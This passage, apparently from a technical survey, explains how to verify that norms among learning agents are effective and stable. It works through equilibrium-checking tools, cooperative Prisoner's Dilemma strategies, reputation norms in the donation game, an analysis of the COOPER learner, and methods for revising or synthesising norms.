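Rational verification is a way to determine what will happen if agents choose their strategies in their own interest. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) defines it as checking whether a property holds on some or every run that a Nash equilibrium can produce.

In the pond at γ = 0.9, the stock survives in at least one equilibrium but not in every one. It survives under turn-taking, which is an equilibrium. "Always harvest" is also an equilibrium, and the stock does not survive under it. An agent whose partner always harvests gets one fish by harvesting at level 2. If it waits, it can expect at most half a fish one step later, when both harvest at level 1.

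At γ = 0.7, it holds in none. Both agents will leave the stock alone at level 1 only if each expects at least 1 from waiting, or 2 in total. But even with perfect coordination, the two could get at most about 1.35 between them from that point. No norm for sharing this pond can therefore be both stable and certain to preserve the stock, so the problem is caused by the rewards or the discount factor, not by turn-taking.

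A designer who can choose the agents' policies needs only one good equilibrium. If the agents will go on adapting, or if other companies choose their policies, the claim should hold in every equilibrium the agents could reach. Brice and colleagues consider an intermediate case, where one player's strategy is fixed and every rational response by the others must meet the specification. This fits a company that controls only its own agent. In the pond at γ = 0.9, the only best reply to a turn-taking agent is to take turns, so the stock survives. In some games with long-run average payoffs, no exact rational response exists, and the fixed strategy then passes automatically. Brice and colleagues therefore also consider responses that are as close to rational as possible.

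Checking every equilibrium is much harder than checking given strategies. Brice and colleagues show that, with discounted rewards, their version of the problem is at least as hard as a long-standing problem for which nobody knows whether a general algorithm exists.

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). The user describes the system and gives each agent a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for claims about a single run, such as "every request is eventually met". EVE can determine whether a Nash equilibrium exists, whether an LTL claim holds on some or every equilibrium run, and what strategies would produce such a run. It assumes that agents see everything and that neither they nor the environment behaves randomly, so it could not handle the pond's uncertain regrowth.

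The general problem with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. If agents see only part of the state and there are more than two of them, the problem is undecidable. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, reduced the cost by restricting the goals. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for claims of the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether some equilibrium meets a specification:

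| Agents' goals | Specification | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average reward | GR(1) | NP-complete |

Long-run average rewards are the closest of these to reinforcement learning. An agent with this objective loses nothing when rewards are delayed, so we can infer little from these results about an agent that prefers earlier rewards.

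The proof for GR(1) goals also shows that these equilibria depend on the threat of joint punishment. An equilibrium exists exactly when there is a repeating run in which, for each agent that misses its goal, the other agents can together keep it from that goal forever, no matter how or when it deviates. The strategies built in the proof follow this run and switch to the joint punishment as soon as an agent deviates. Trained networks may never have learned such a punishment. If they haven't, an agent can still gain by deviating, even if the networks' run matches an equilibrium run exactly.

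### Equilibria in PRISM-games

PRISM-games extends the PRISM model checker to games with probabilities and simultaneous moves. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) added a search for welfare-optimal subgame-perfect equilibria, which are those with the highest total payoff.

Their first example is a stag hunt between one player and a coalition of two others. It has three equilibria. If nobody cooperates, the player gets 2 and the coalition gets 4. A second equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random, has the same expected payoffs. If everybody cooperates, the player gets 6 and the coalition gets 9, and this is the only welfare-optimal equilibrium. A formula stating that the sides can reach a total of 15 is therefore true. It would still be true if agents trained in this game had settled on the first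 equilibrium, where each side refuses to cooperate because the other refuses, since the formula depends only on the rules of the game and not on the trained networks. To learn what the trained agents do, the analyst has to put their policies into the model, compute the total, and then compare V with W for each agent.

Small changes to the rewards can also remove a turn-taking equilibrium. In another example, two users share a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission, and simultaneous transmissions interfere. If each user wants to get its message through eventually, there are two welfare-optimal equilibria, one for each order of taking turns. If each wants to be among the first to succeed, the only welfare-optimal equilibrium has both transmitting at once.

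To find equilibria, PRISM-games works backwards from the end of play and solves a small game in every state at every step. In the pond, this gives a surprising answer. Suppose both agents know that play stops after 100 steps, and leave discounting aside. At the last step, both harvest whatever the stock, which gives each of them 1 at level 2 and an expected 0.5 at level 1. With two steps left at level 1, waiting together would give each

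0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95,

but harvesting alone pays 1, so both harvest. At level 2 with two steps left, harvesting also pays more, whatever the other agent does. The values are then the same as before, so the argument repeats all the way back to the start. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both agents harvest at the first step and end with a total of 2. Turn-taking would have given them 47.6.

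Agents that cannot see a clock cannot time their defection in this way. A random end is a better model for them, and a 10% chance of stopping at each step has the same effect as γ = 0.9. Turn-taking is then an equilibrium with a total payoff of about 5.03, but the recursion that Kwiatkowska and colleagues give would not find it. The recursion starts with all payoffs at zero, as if no steps were left, and every iteration gives the same result, in which both agents harvest and the total is 2. Their correctness argument also relates the computed values to those of finite games, so "welfare-optimal" here means the best that backward reasoning can reach. A poor equilibrium reported by the tool does not prove that a learned norm is unstable, and comparing V and W directly is the safer test.

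The model size the tool can handle depends on how often agents have real choices. In a network protocol where users mostly wait, building and checking a model with 2.3 million states took about five minutes. In a version of the wireless channel where users choose in almost every state, a model with only 26,000 states took nearly two hours. Solving the small games takes up most of the running time.

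The 2018 version handles two sides, each of which can be a coalition, and the researchers later extended the method to more than two. In the 2022 work that supplied the three-car junction, Kwiatkowska and colleagues added correlated equilibria, in which agents follow a shared random signal and none gains by ignoring its instruction. They tested the method on a public goods game where players invest part of their capital each month and share the multiplied total equally. With four players and about 392,000 states, finding the welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium took 72 seconds, and finding the welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium took 35. The gap is often much wider. With four users of the network protocol, the Nash equilibrium took about 17 minutes and the correlated one took about one minute. In randomly generated one-shot games with eight players and two actions each, the search for a Nash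 equilibrium reached the 30-minute limit without finishing, while the search for a correlated one took 0.3 seconds. A norm that relies on a public signal, such as a traffic light, can therefore be much easier to analyse.

All these results require exact transition probabilities. In the pond at γ = 0.85, turn-taking is stable only if the chance of regrowth is at least about 0.69. An analyst who has estimated that chance as between 0.6 and 0.95 cannot tell whether the norm is stable. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) ext
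ends PRISM-games to accept such intervals. The method looks for a robust equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every probability in the intervals. One may not exist even when the game has an equilibrium for each exact set of probabilities, because those equilibria can differ. Among robust equilibria, the method chooses the one with the highest total payoff under the least favourable probabilities.

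With these probability intervals, each transition must either be impossible or have a minimum probability above zero. An analyst who does not know whether a certain failure ever occurs therefore cannot give it the interval from 0 to 0.001, and has to check the model both with and without the failure.

### Rules that cooperate and cannot be exploited

For very simple agents, researchers can check every possible rule. Murase and Baek (2020) did this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. A memory-two strategy chooses its next move from what both players did in the last two rounds. There are 16 such histories and two possible moves after each, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic strategies.

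They tested each strategy for two properties:

- It is efficient if two players who both use it cooperate almost all the time, provided that accidental moves are rare enough.
- It is defensible if no opponent can get a higher long-run average than the player using it.

Of the 65,536 strategies, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only 8 are both. None of the 16 memory-one strategies has both properties. "Always cooperate" is efficient, but anyone can exploit it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is defensible, but one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. In the helping game, even very rare accidents reduce the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players from 2 to 1.

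The two properties together guarantee stability. In this kind of dilemma, the players' average payoffs cannot add up to more than 2R, the total from mutual cooperation. If the opponent never gets more than the player, the opponent gets at most R. An opponent who adopts the player's strategy gets R, so no other strategy can do better, however long its memory. The argument depends only on the general order of the payoffs.

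To test whether a strategy is defensible, Murase and Baek draw a graph with one node for each history. The strategy fixes the player's move at every node, so each node has two outgoing arrows, one for each move the opponent could make. Any long run of play eventually consists of cycles in this graph. The strategy is defensible if, in every cycle, the opponent exploits the player no more often than the player exploits the opponent. An analyst could run the same test on a single short-memory rule extracted from a trained network.

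About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strategies are possible when players remember the last three rounds. That is too many to test one by one, so Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to test them in groups. They found about 7 trillion with both properties, or roughly one in 2.6 million. One of these, which they call CAPRI, follows five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish an opponent's defection once, take any chance to recover from mutual defection, and defect otherwise. If a player defects by accident, the other defects once in return while the first cooperates, and then both resume cooperation.

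These guarantees concern long-run averages without discounting. A player who defects once against CAPRI in the helping game and then accepts the punishment gets payoffs of 3 and then −1 instead of 2 and 2. Defecting gains more if 3 − γ is greater than 2 + 2γ, so an agent with a discount factor γ below one third would break the rule. Both properties are also harder to achieve in larger groups. Murase and Baek report that a strategy for a public goods game with n players needs a memory of at least n rounds to have both. Researchers had found examples for three players but none for more.

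### When an owner swaps the learning algorithm

The checks above test whether an agent would gain by choosing another policy. When agents learn after deployment, an owner might also gain by choosing another learning algorithm. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, separates the base game, where agents choose actions, from a learning game, where each owner submits an algorithm and receives its long-run average reward. The submitted algorithms form a learning equilibrium if no owner can gain by submitting a different one.

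The B-or-S game shows why an equilibrium in the base game is not enough. Suppose both players have learned to choose S and get 2 each. If the first player switches to B while the second stays with S, both get nothing, so the pair is in equilibrium. But the first player's owner could submit a program that always chooses B. If the second agent is an ordinary learner, it will find that B now gives it 1 and S gives it 0, and will switch to B. The first owner then gets 4 per round instead of 2.

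Clifton and Riché propose an algorithm that punishes such departures. The owners first agree on a measure of group welfare. In each block of play, the agents learn and follow the policies that maximise this measure. If the other agent departs from them, the algorithm spends the next block learning and applying the policy that holds that agent's payoff down, then returns to cooperation once a block passes without a departure. If the owners in the B-or-S game had agreed on the equal outcome, the second agent could punish the first by choosing B a third of the time. The first would then average at most 4/3, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

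They prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium, but only under demanding assumptions. Each agent must be able to verify whether the other's actions come from the agreed algorithm, which competing companies may not allow. The game must also be uniformly ergodic, which roughly means that the effects of early events fade. The pond fails this condition because an agent that empties it while still learning destroys all later rewards, so no later punishment can matter. The theorem also counts only long-run average reward, so a temporary advantage, however large, does not count as a gain for an owner.

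Without direct verification, an agent has to infer from the other's behaviour whether it is following the agreed algorithm. Clifton and Riché tested a version that fits two models to the other agent's recent actions, one assuming a cooperative learner and one without that assumption, and punishes when a statistical test favours the second. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies learned to cooperate. Against a learner that pursued only its own reward, the algorithm detected the defection and play ended in mutual defection, so the selfish learner did not profit. The experiment tested only one alternative algorithm, and the agents knew each other's learning rate. An owner seeking an advantage could submit any program, including one designed to pass the statistical test while defecting just often enough to gain.

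## A complete proof for reputation norms

Checking effectiveness and stability usually takes a computer, but an analyst can check both by hand, even allowing for errors, for one family of norms, which tells agents whom to help based on reputation. Biologists call the mechanism indirect reciprocity. An agent that helps others earns a good reputation and then receives help from agents it may never have met.

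### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. In each round, two agents are drawn at random from a very large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. If the donor helps, its payoff falls by c and the recipient's rises by b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are the same as in the helping game, but only one agent moves at a time. Refusing always leaves the donor better off by c in that round, and the two agents are unlikely to meet again, so the recipient has little chance to repay or punish the donor.

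Reputation lets the rest of the population respond instead. Each agent has a label, good or bad, and all agents see the same labels. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, divide a norm for this game into two rules:

- The action rule S(X, Y) gives the donor's action, help or refuse, when the donor has reputation X and the recipient has reputation Y.
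- The assessment rule R(X, Y, A) gives the probability that the donor has a good reputation after taking action A. The recipient's reputation stays as it was.

A third-order norm can use everything in these definitions. A second-order norm ignores the donor's own reputation, and a first-order norm assesses donors by their actions alone.

### How enumeration found the leading eight

If the assessment rule is deterministic, the number of possible norms is finite. There are four contexts, because the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad. The action rule has one yes-or-no entry for each context, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. The assessment rule has one for each combination of context and action, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Together they make 16 × 256 = 4,096 norms. "Good" and "bad" are only labels, so swapping them throughout a norm produces an equivalent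 norm. Counting equivalent norms once leaves 2,080.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, examined all 4,096 cases. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, set out a procedure for a search of this kind:

1. Suppose that everyone follows the norm, with occasional errors, and compute the share of agents that are good in the long run.
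2. Compute how often donors help, and reject the norm if the rate is too low.
3. Compute the payoff of a rare agent that follows a different action rule, for each of the 15 alternatives.
4. Keep the norm if every such agent earns strictly less than the others.

The first two steps check effectiveness and the last two check stability. A norm that passes the stability check is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any rare deviant does strictly worse once the whole population has adopted the norm. Varying only the action rule is enough because a rare deviant has no influence on the public labels, whatever it privately thinks of other agents.

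Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight successful norms, now known as the leading eight. They have these entries in common:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor should | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | good or bad | good |
| bad | good | help | good | bad |
| bad | bad | depends on the next two entries | good or bad | good or bad |

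Three assessment entries are free, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. These entries also determine the one open action, whether a bad donor should help a bad recipient. The donor should help only if helping would make the donor good and refusing would not. The three entries can vary because they hardly affect a population in which errors are rare. Two bad agents seldom meet, and a good donor helps a bad recipient only if it departs from the norm.

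Each fixed entry has a purpose. Good agents help one another and keep their reputations. An agent that refuses a good recipient becomes bad and stops receiving help, but it can recover by helping a good recipient. A good agent can refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation.

In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) derived the same eight norms algebraically. They also found a "secondary sixteen", which work only if b is more than twice c. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and still becomes good again. Because the donor can recover without helping, a bad reputation is a weaker threat, and b must be larger relative to c. With b = 3, c = 1 and very rare errors, 24 norms therefore pass both checks. The leading eight are the only ones that work for every b greater than c.

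Enumeration soon becomes impractical as norms get more complicated. When Murase and colleagues added a third label, "neutral", they had to search about 33 billion norms on a supercomputer. They found 2,067,861 that were cooperative and stable at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tested from 1.1 to 10. A fourth label would bring the total to about 5 × 10²². If the assessment rule can assign reputations probabilistically, the number of norms is infinite.

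### The stability theorem

Glynatsi and colleagues avoid the search by giving a condition that an analyst can test on any single norm, including norms with probabilistic assessment rules. They assume that the population is so large that a deviant never meets another deviant, and that each new label is wrong with probability μ. Let R and R̃ be the probabilities of assigning a good reputation before and after these errors are included. If the assessment rule is deterministic, R̃ is 1 − μ where R is 1, and μ where R is 0.

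The other quantity is Δv, the long-run value of a good reputation. It is the total extra payoff that an agent can expect, over all later rounds, if it is good now instead of bad. The theorem states that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, in each of the four contexts,

[R̃(X, Y, help) − R̃(X, Y, refuse)] × Δv > c where the norm tells the donor to help,

[R̃(X, Y, help) − R̃(X, Y, refuse)] × Δv < c where the norm tells the donor to refuse.

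The left side is the increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation from helping, multiplied by the value of that reputation. If this product exceeds the cost of helping, the donor should help. The four comparisons replace the 15 payoff calculations because, as in the pond, an agent that cannot gain by departing once cannot gain by departing repeatedly.

For many second-order norms, Δv is simply b. Take a norm under which donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and compare two agents, one good and one bad. In the next round, each is equally likely to be the recipient or the donor:

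- As the recipient, the good agent gets b and the bad agent gets nothing. Both keep their labels, so the good agent still has its advantage of Δv.
- As the donor, each does the same thing and has the same chance of a good reputation afterwards, because the norm ignores the donor's own label. The advantage ends.

This gives

Δv = ½(b + Δv) + ½ × 0, and therefore Δv = b.

An agent is the recipient once, on average, before its next turn as donor, so a good reputation is worth one extra act of help.

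Under a third-order norm, a label can outlast the agent's next turn as donor. Staying, one of the leading eight, leaves a bad donor bad if its recipient is also bad, whatever the donor does. With an assessment error of 0.05, the advantage persists through a turn as donor about 4.7% of the time, so Δv = b / (1 − 0.047), or about 3.15 when b = 3. Because Δv is larger, the norm can tolerate a smaller benefit from helping. Glynatsi and colleagues found that Staying was stable over the widest range of error rates among the leading eight.

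The theorem does not discount later payoffs, but most reinforcement learners do. With a discount factor γ per round, the equation becomes Δv = ½(b + γΔv), so Δv = b / (2 − γ). The reward for helping also starts one round later, so the analyst compares the cost with γb / (2 − γ) times the gain in reputation. A norm that passes the undiscounted test can therefore fail for an agent with a low γ.

### Two norms checked by hand

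Stern Judging, another of the leading eight, gives a donor a good reputation for helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. A simpler norm gives a donor a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, regardless of the recipient's reputation. Under both norms, donors should help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Both ignore the donor's own reputation, so Δv = b and each row of the table covers two contexts. The figures are for b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error of 0.05.

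| Norm | Recipient | Chance of good reputation after helping | After refusing | Difference × 3 | Norm requires | Does obeying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.7 | help | yes, 2.7 > 1 |
| Stern Judging | bad | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.7 | refuse | yes, −2.7 < 1 |
| Actions alone | good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.7 | help | yes, 2.7 > 1 |
| Actions alone | bad | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.7 | refuse | no, 2.7 > 1 |

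Stern Judging passes in every context, so it is evolutionarily stable. It is also effective. Every donor that follows it has a 95% chance of a good reputation afterwards, so in the long run 95% of agents have good reputations and donors help in 95% of rounds. If agents discount later rewards, the norm remains stable as long as the discount factor γ is above about 0.54.

Judging by actions alone fails because a donor that refuses a bad recipient, as the norm requires, loses its own good reputation. By helping instead, it pays 1 and gains 2.7. Nor is the norm very cooperative if everyone obeys it. If h is the share of good agents, donors help with probability h, and

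h = 0.95h + 0.05(1 − h), so h = 0.5.

Donors therefore help in only half of all rounds, for any error rate above zero. Each agent that becomes bad by mistake makes the next donor it meets bad as well, so bad reputations spread.

If agents respond by helping everyone, even bad agents receive help, so a good reputation brings no advantage. Then Δv = 0, and no donor has a reason to help. "Always refuse" also makes Δv = 0, so it passes the theorem's test because the left side is 0 in every context, which is less than c. Like "never help" in the helping game, it is stable but not cooperative.

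A norm called Generous Scoring falls exactly on the boundary between passing and failing. It bases reputations on actions, but randomly excuses some refusals. With the values above, the assessment rule assigns a good reputation to a refusing donor about 63% of the time. Helping then raises the chance of a good reputation by one third, which is worth exactly 1, the cost of helping. If everyone follows the norm, donors help in 92.5% of rounds, and an agent earns 1.85 on average from one turn in each role. An agent that always refuses earns the same. Generous Scoring is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable. Agents that always refuse could accumulate by chance until cooperation declined.

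The size of a deviant's loss can matter too. Simple Standing is the same as Stern Judging except that a donor keeps a good reputation whatever it does to a bad recipient. Glynatsi and colleagues show that the two norms are stable under exactly the same conditions. But a donor that helps a bad recipient loses only its cost of 1 under Simple Standing, and 3.7 under Stern Judging. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why Stern Judging has done better in evolutionary simulations.

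### Other errors and costly punishment

Agents can also misread or botch an action. Suppose that observers mistake a refusal for help with probability 0.1, perhaps because the donor hides it, and that an agent that intends to help fails to do so with probability 0.05. The theorem still applies after the analyst adjusts the chances of a good reputation. Under Stern Judging with a good recipient, they become:

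- after refusing: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14
- after intending to help: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.9095.

The difference is 0.7695. Failed attempts reduce the average benefit and the average cost by the same 5%, so that factor cancels, and the norm is stable if 0.7695b is greater than c. This means that b/c must be above about 1.30. In general, the limit is

b/c > 1 / [(1 − misperception)(1 − implementation error)(1 − 2μ)].

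With assessment errors alone, the limit was 1.11. Since b/c is 3 here, Stern Judging remains stable by a wide margin. Cooperation falls more, with the share of good agents dropping to about 90% and donors successfully helping in about 86% of rounds. A claim that donors help at least 90% of the time would have been true with assessment errors alone but is now false, although no agent has any more reason to break the norm.

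Punishing offenders in the berry world was worthwhile only because of the experimenters' bonus, but reputation can provide the reward instead. Glynatsi and colleagues add a third action, in which the donor gives up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2, and that donors earn a good reputation only by helping good recipients and punishing bad ones. A good reputation is then worth b + β = 5, because good recipients gain b = 3 and bad ones lose β = 2. With an assessment error of 0.05, a donor that refuses to help a bad recipient but doesn't punish it saves 1 and gives up 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so punishing is the better choice.

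The punishing norm creates a stronger incentive, but agents earn less under it. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an agent earns 1.75 on average, compared with 1.9 under Stern Judging, because agents still punish the 5% whose bad labels are mistakes. If Stern Judging is already stable, adding punishment only lowers everyone's payoff.

### A reputation rule that agents learned

Researchers found all these norms by writing down the possibilities and testing them. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* presents COOPER, the reputation-learning algorithm mentioned earlier. In the main experiments, ten agents meet in random pairs over 50-step episodes. Each agent stores its opinion of every other agent as a number from −1 to 1, starting at 0, and shares its opinions with its neighbours in a social network.

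A COOPER agent has three networks. The first combines the agent's opinions with its neighbours' gossip. The second, the policy, uses the result to choose an action. The third then updates the agent's opinion of its partner, using their last two encounters. All three learn from the game's rewards, and nothing in the design makes a high number for an opinion mean "good".

The researchers first placed a single COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others cooperated only with agents whose reputation was above 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to pass this threshold. The others then cooperated with it, and as it spread favourable opinions of them, they began to cooperate with one another too. Another test included two agents that always cooperated. The COOPER agent cooperated with them slightly less often than with the rest, which suggests that it had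 learned to exploit them.

The researchers then trained groups of only COOPER agents. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, ten agents cooperated 72.6% of the time on a network where a few agents had many neighbours. Agents trained with a standard algorithm and no reputation networks ended up defecting. COOPER also did better than Ren, Yao and colleagues' method, which scales an agent's reward by its reputation (*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In a grid game where taking a coin of the wrong colour hurts the other player, COOPER's improvement was only moderate.

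Cooperation depended heavily on the conditions of training:

| Change from the ten-agent group | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| none | 72.6% |
| 30 agents, same number of training steps | 39.8% |
| 60 agents, same number of training steps | 33.6% |
| all opinions start at 1 | 38% |
| all opinions start at −1 | 56% |
| agents may pass on false opinions | 47% |

A proof about one trained group would therefore reveal little about a group trained under other conditions. Even within a group, agents could follow different rules. When all ten were neighbours, they converged on the same rule, but on the uneven network, well-connected agents behaved differently from those with few neighbours.

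The rule shared by COOPER agents in the fully connected group looks almost like the reverse of the leading eight. These agents tended to defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. In the researchers' comparison, agents following the leading eight generally cooperate with a partner that cooperated last time and defect otherwise.

As the paper summarises the rule, an agent cooperates if its partner's reputation is above −0.3, defects if it is below −0.6, and does a mixture of the two in between. The partner's reputation then falls by about 1 if the agent cooperated and rises by about 1 if it defected. Reputation therefore works like a record of favours owed, in that an agent that has just received help is less likely to be helped next.

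### Testing the learned rule

The researchers claim that COOPER's policy is a Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove it. They consider two agents that each choose whether to help the other at the same time, and work through a single deviation in which one agent, B, refuses once and then returns to the rule. The table adds the case where B always refuses:

| What agent B does | First round | Second round | Total for two rounds |
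|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refuses once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After two rounds, the other agent is ready to help B again in every case, so the pattern repeats. Refusing once gives the same total as obeying, which contradicts the claim that every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, refusing once gives slightly more. Always refusing gives two and a half times as much as obeying, so the rule as summarised is not an equilibrium.

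The same failure occurs when an analyst translates the rule into the table of contexts. Reputations above −0.3 count as good and those below −0.6 as bad. Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, as under Stern Judging. But helping and refusing change only the recipient's reputation, so the donor's chance of a good reputation is the same either way. The left side of the theorem's condition is therefore 0, while the cost is 0.3, so the donor never gains by helping.

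The original theorem covers norms that leave recipients' reputations unchanged, but Murase and Hilbe also studied norms that update them. Of 524,800 distinct norms, they found 2,944 that were cooperative and stable when errors were rare. Under all 2,944, a good donor risks losing its good reputation if it refuses to help a good recipient, and a good recipient stays good after a good donor helps it. COOPER's summarised rule violates both conditions.

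This result applies to the summary, and the trained networks may behave differently. They also respond to gossip and to an agent's own reputation, so an agent that always refused might get less help than the table suggests. The paper's own account is not entirely consistent either, since it elsewhere infers from the effect of starting opinions that cooperators tend to receive higher reputations. To test the networks themselves, an analyst could proceed as follows:

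1. Find the reputation at which the policy switches between helping and refusing, and use it to divide good from bad.
2. Query the policy in each of the four contexts to fill in the action rule.
3. Query the updating networks for each context and action, using many reputations within each label. The share of results above the dividing line gives the assessment rule as a probability.
4. Measure how often agents depart from the action rule, and how often two agents disagree about a third.
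5. Compute the share of good agents, the rate of cooperation and Δv, and make the four comparisons.

In COOPER's donation game, a second-order rule would pass the test for good recipients only if helping raised the donor's chance of a good reputation by more than c/b = 0.6. Stern Judging would meet this condition if the assessment error rate were below 20%, so the payoffs allow a stable cooperative norm.

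Two labels may be too coarse for networks that use a continuous scale. With three labels, checking one norm is still easy, because an analyst only has to compare the learned action rule with 511 alternatives, but searching all 33 billion norms is not. Disagreement among agents is harder to handle, because the theorem assumes that everyone sees the same labels. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* notes that the leading eight sustain cooperation less well when agents judge privately from noisy information. If the analyst finds frequent disagreement in the fourth step, they can still fix the policies of nine agents and train the tenth to exploit them. If the tenth agent earns more than it did under the norm, the norm is unstable. If it doesn't, the norm may be stable, or the training may have missed the best deviation.

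## Repairing or replacing a norm that fails

A failed check usually produces a counterexample that suggests what to repair. If the model checker returns a run in which a pond agent harvests at level 1, the agents need changing rather than the norm, because turn-taking already forbids this. If the run shows two obedient agents waiting forever, the norm doesn't specify enough. If the stability check finds a plan that has a higher payoff than obeying, the payoffs may be the problem.

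When a norm fails, the analyst can revise the norm or its sanction, find a new norm, restrict what the agents can do, or add an institution such as binding contracts. These options are listed from the smallest change to the largest. After any of them, the analyst has to repeat the checks, because a repair can break a property that held before.

### Revising the norm or its sanction

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) represents a norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline after which it lapses, and a sanction. A revision is a relaxation if it permits everything the old norm permitted and more, and a strengthening if it permits only part of what the old norm did. Any other change to what the norm permits is an alteration.

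Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, where the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes. A car that keeps to the limit needs at least 40 minutes. They suggest three ways to relax the limit: apply it only in heavy traffic, raise it to 20 km/h, or lift it halfway along the road.

None of these guarantees the goal. With the limit at 20 km/h, a car can cross in 30 minutes, but a slower car may still take 40. A relaxation keeps every run the old norm allowed, including the counterexample, so it can make a good run possible but can never repair a claim about all obedient runs. A strengthening can remove the counterexample, but here it would leave only runs that are too slow. The designer needs an alteration, such as a higher limit together with a minimum average speed of just over 17 km/h.

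Dell'Anna and colleagues also consider changing only the sanction. Cutting the fine for speeding from €10,000 to €5 would help meet the 35-minute goal because more cars would speed. But the goal would then depend on cars breaking the norm, which would rule out any proof that assumes compliance. Their analysis is preliminary, includes no experiments, and assumes that monitors detect every violation.

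A sanction is more useful when a norm is effective but unstable. In the helping game, a player who stops helping gains 1 whatever the other player does, so any fine above 1 makes helping the better choice.

For the pond, the fine has to outweigh the largest temptation. At γ = 0.7, where no norm for sharing the pond is both stable and certain to preserve the stock, a fine can still help because it changes the payoffs. Each forbidden harvest pays 1 and ends the game, so the fine must exceed the difference between 1 and the value of complying:

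| Moment | Value of complying, γ = 0.7 | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, just after own turn | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Level 2, the other's turn | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Level 1, just before own turn | 0.87 | 0.13 |

A fine of 0.6 is enough of a deterrent if the agent pays it for every violation. If the monitor catches only half of all violations, the fine must exceed 1.17. Fines deter deliberate violations but not accidental ones, and someone has to collect them. If another agent collects them, the analyst also has to check that this agent benefits from doing so.

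Changing the content of the norm helps much less here. If the agents decided each turn by a shared coin toss instead of alternating, the γ above which the norm is stable would only fall from 0.828 to 0.824.

### Searching for a new norm

If no small revision works, an analyst can search for a norm with an algorithm. Huang and colleagues define norm synthesis as deciding, for a given model and goal, whether any norm makes the goal true. This is harder than checking a proposed norm. The pond model has four states with fish and four joint actions in each. A norm can permit any non-empty set of these actions, which gives 15 options per state and 15⁴ = 50,625 norms. Each is easy to check, but 20 such states would give about 3 × 10²³ norms.

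A computer can check one norm quickly (in polynomial time), but finding a static norm is NP-complete, which means no known method always does it quickly. Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete for norms with memory. Huang and colleagues' algorithm for these norms treats the model as a tree of all possible futures. A norm cuts branches off the tree, and the algorithm tests whether some set of cuts leaves a tree that meets the goal. The device that recognises suitable trees can be exponentially large in the length of the goal formula, so a short, simple goal makes synthesis much easier.

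A norm found in this way is effective by construction, provided that everyone obeys. It may still be unstable. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, therefore search for norms that agents have no reason to abandon. Their method works on a running simulation:

1. Watch for conflicts, such as two cars colliding. Record what each car could see one step earlier, and treat that situation as a game.
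2. Create a norm for every way of forbidding the actions that led to the conflict. If two cars collided at a junction, the candidates are "never give way", "give way to the right", "give way to the left" and "always give way".
3. Hand out the candidates equally among the cars and record the rewards they earn, giving more weight to recent ones.
4. Increase the share of cars that use a norm if it earns more than average, and reduce the share if it earns less.

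The last two steps repeat until the shares stop changing. The update is

new share = old share + old share × (norm's fitness − average fitness),

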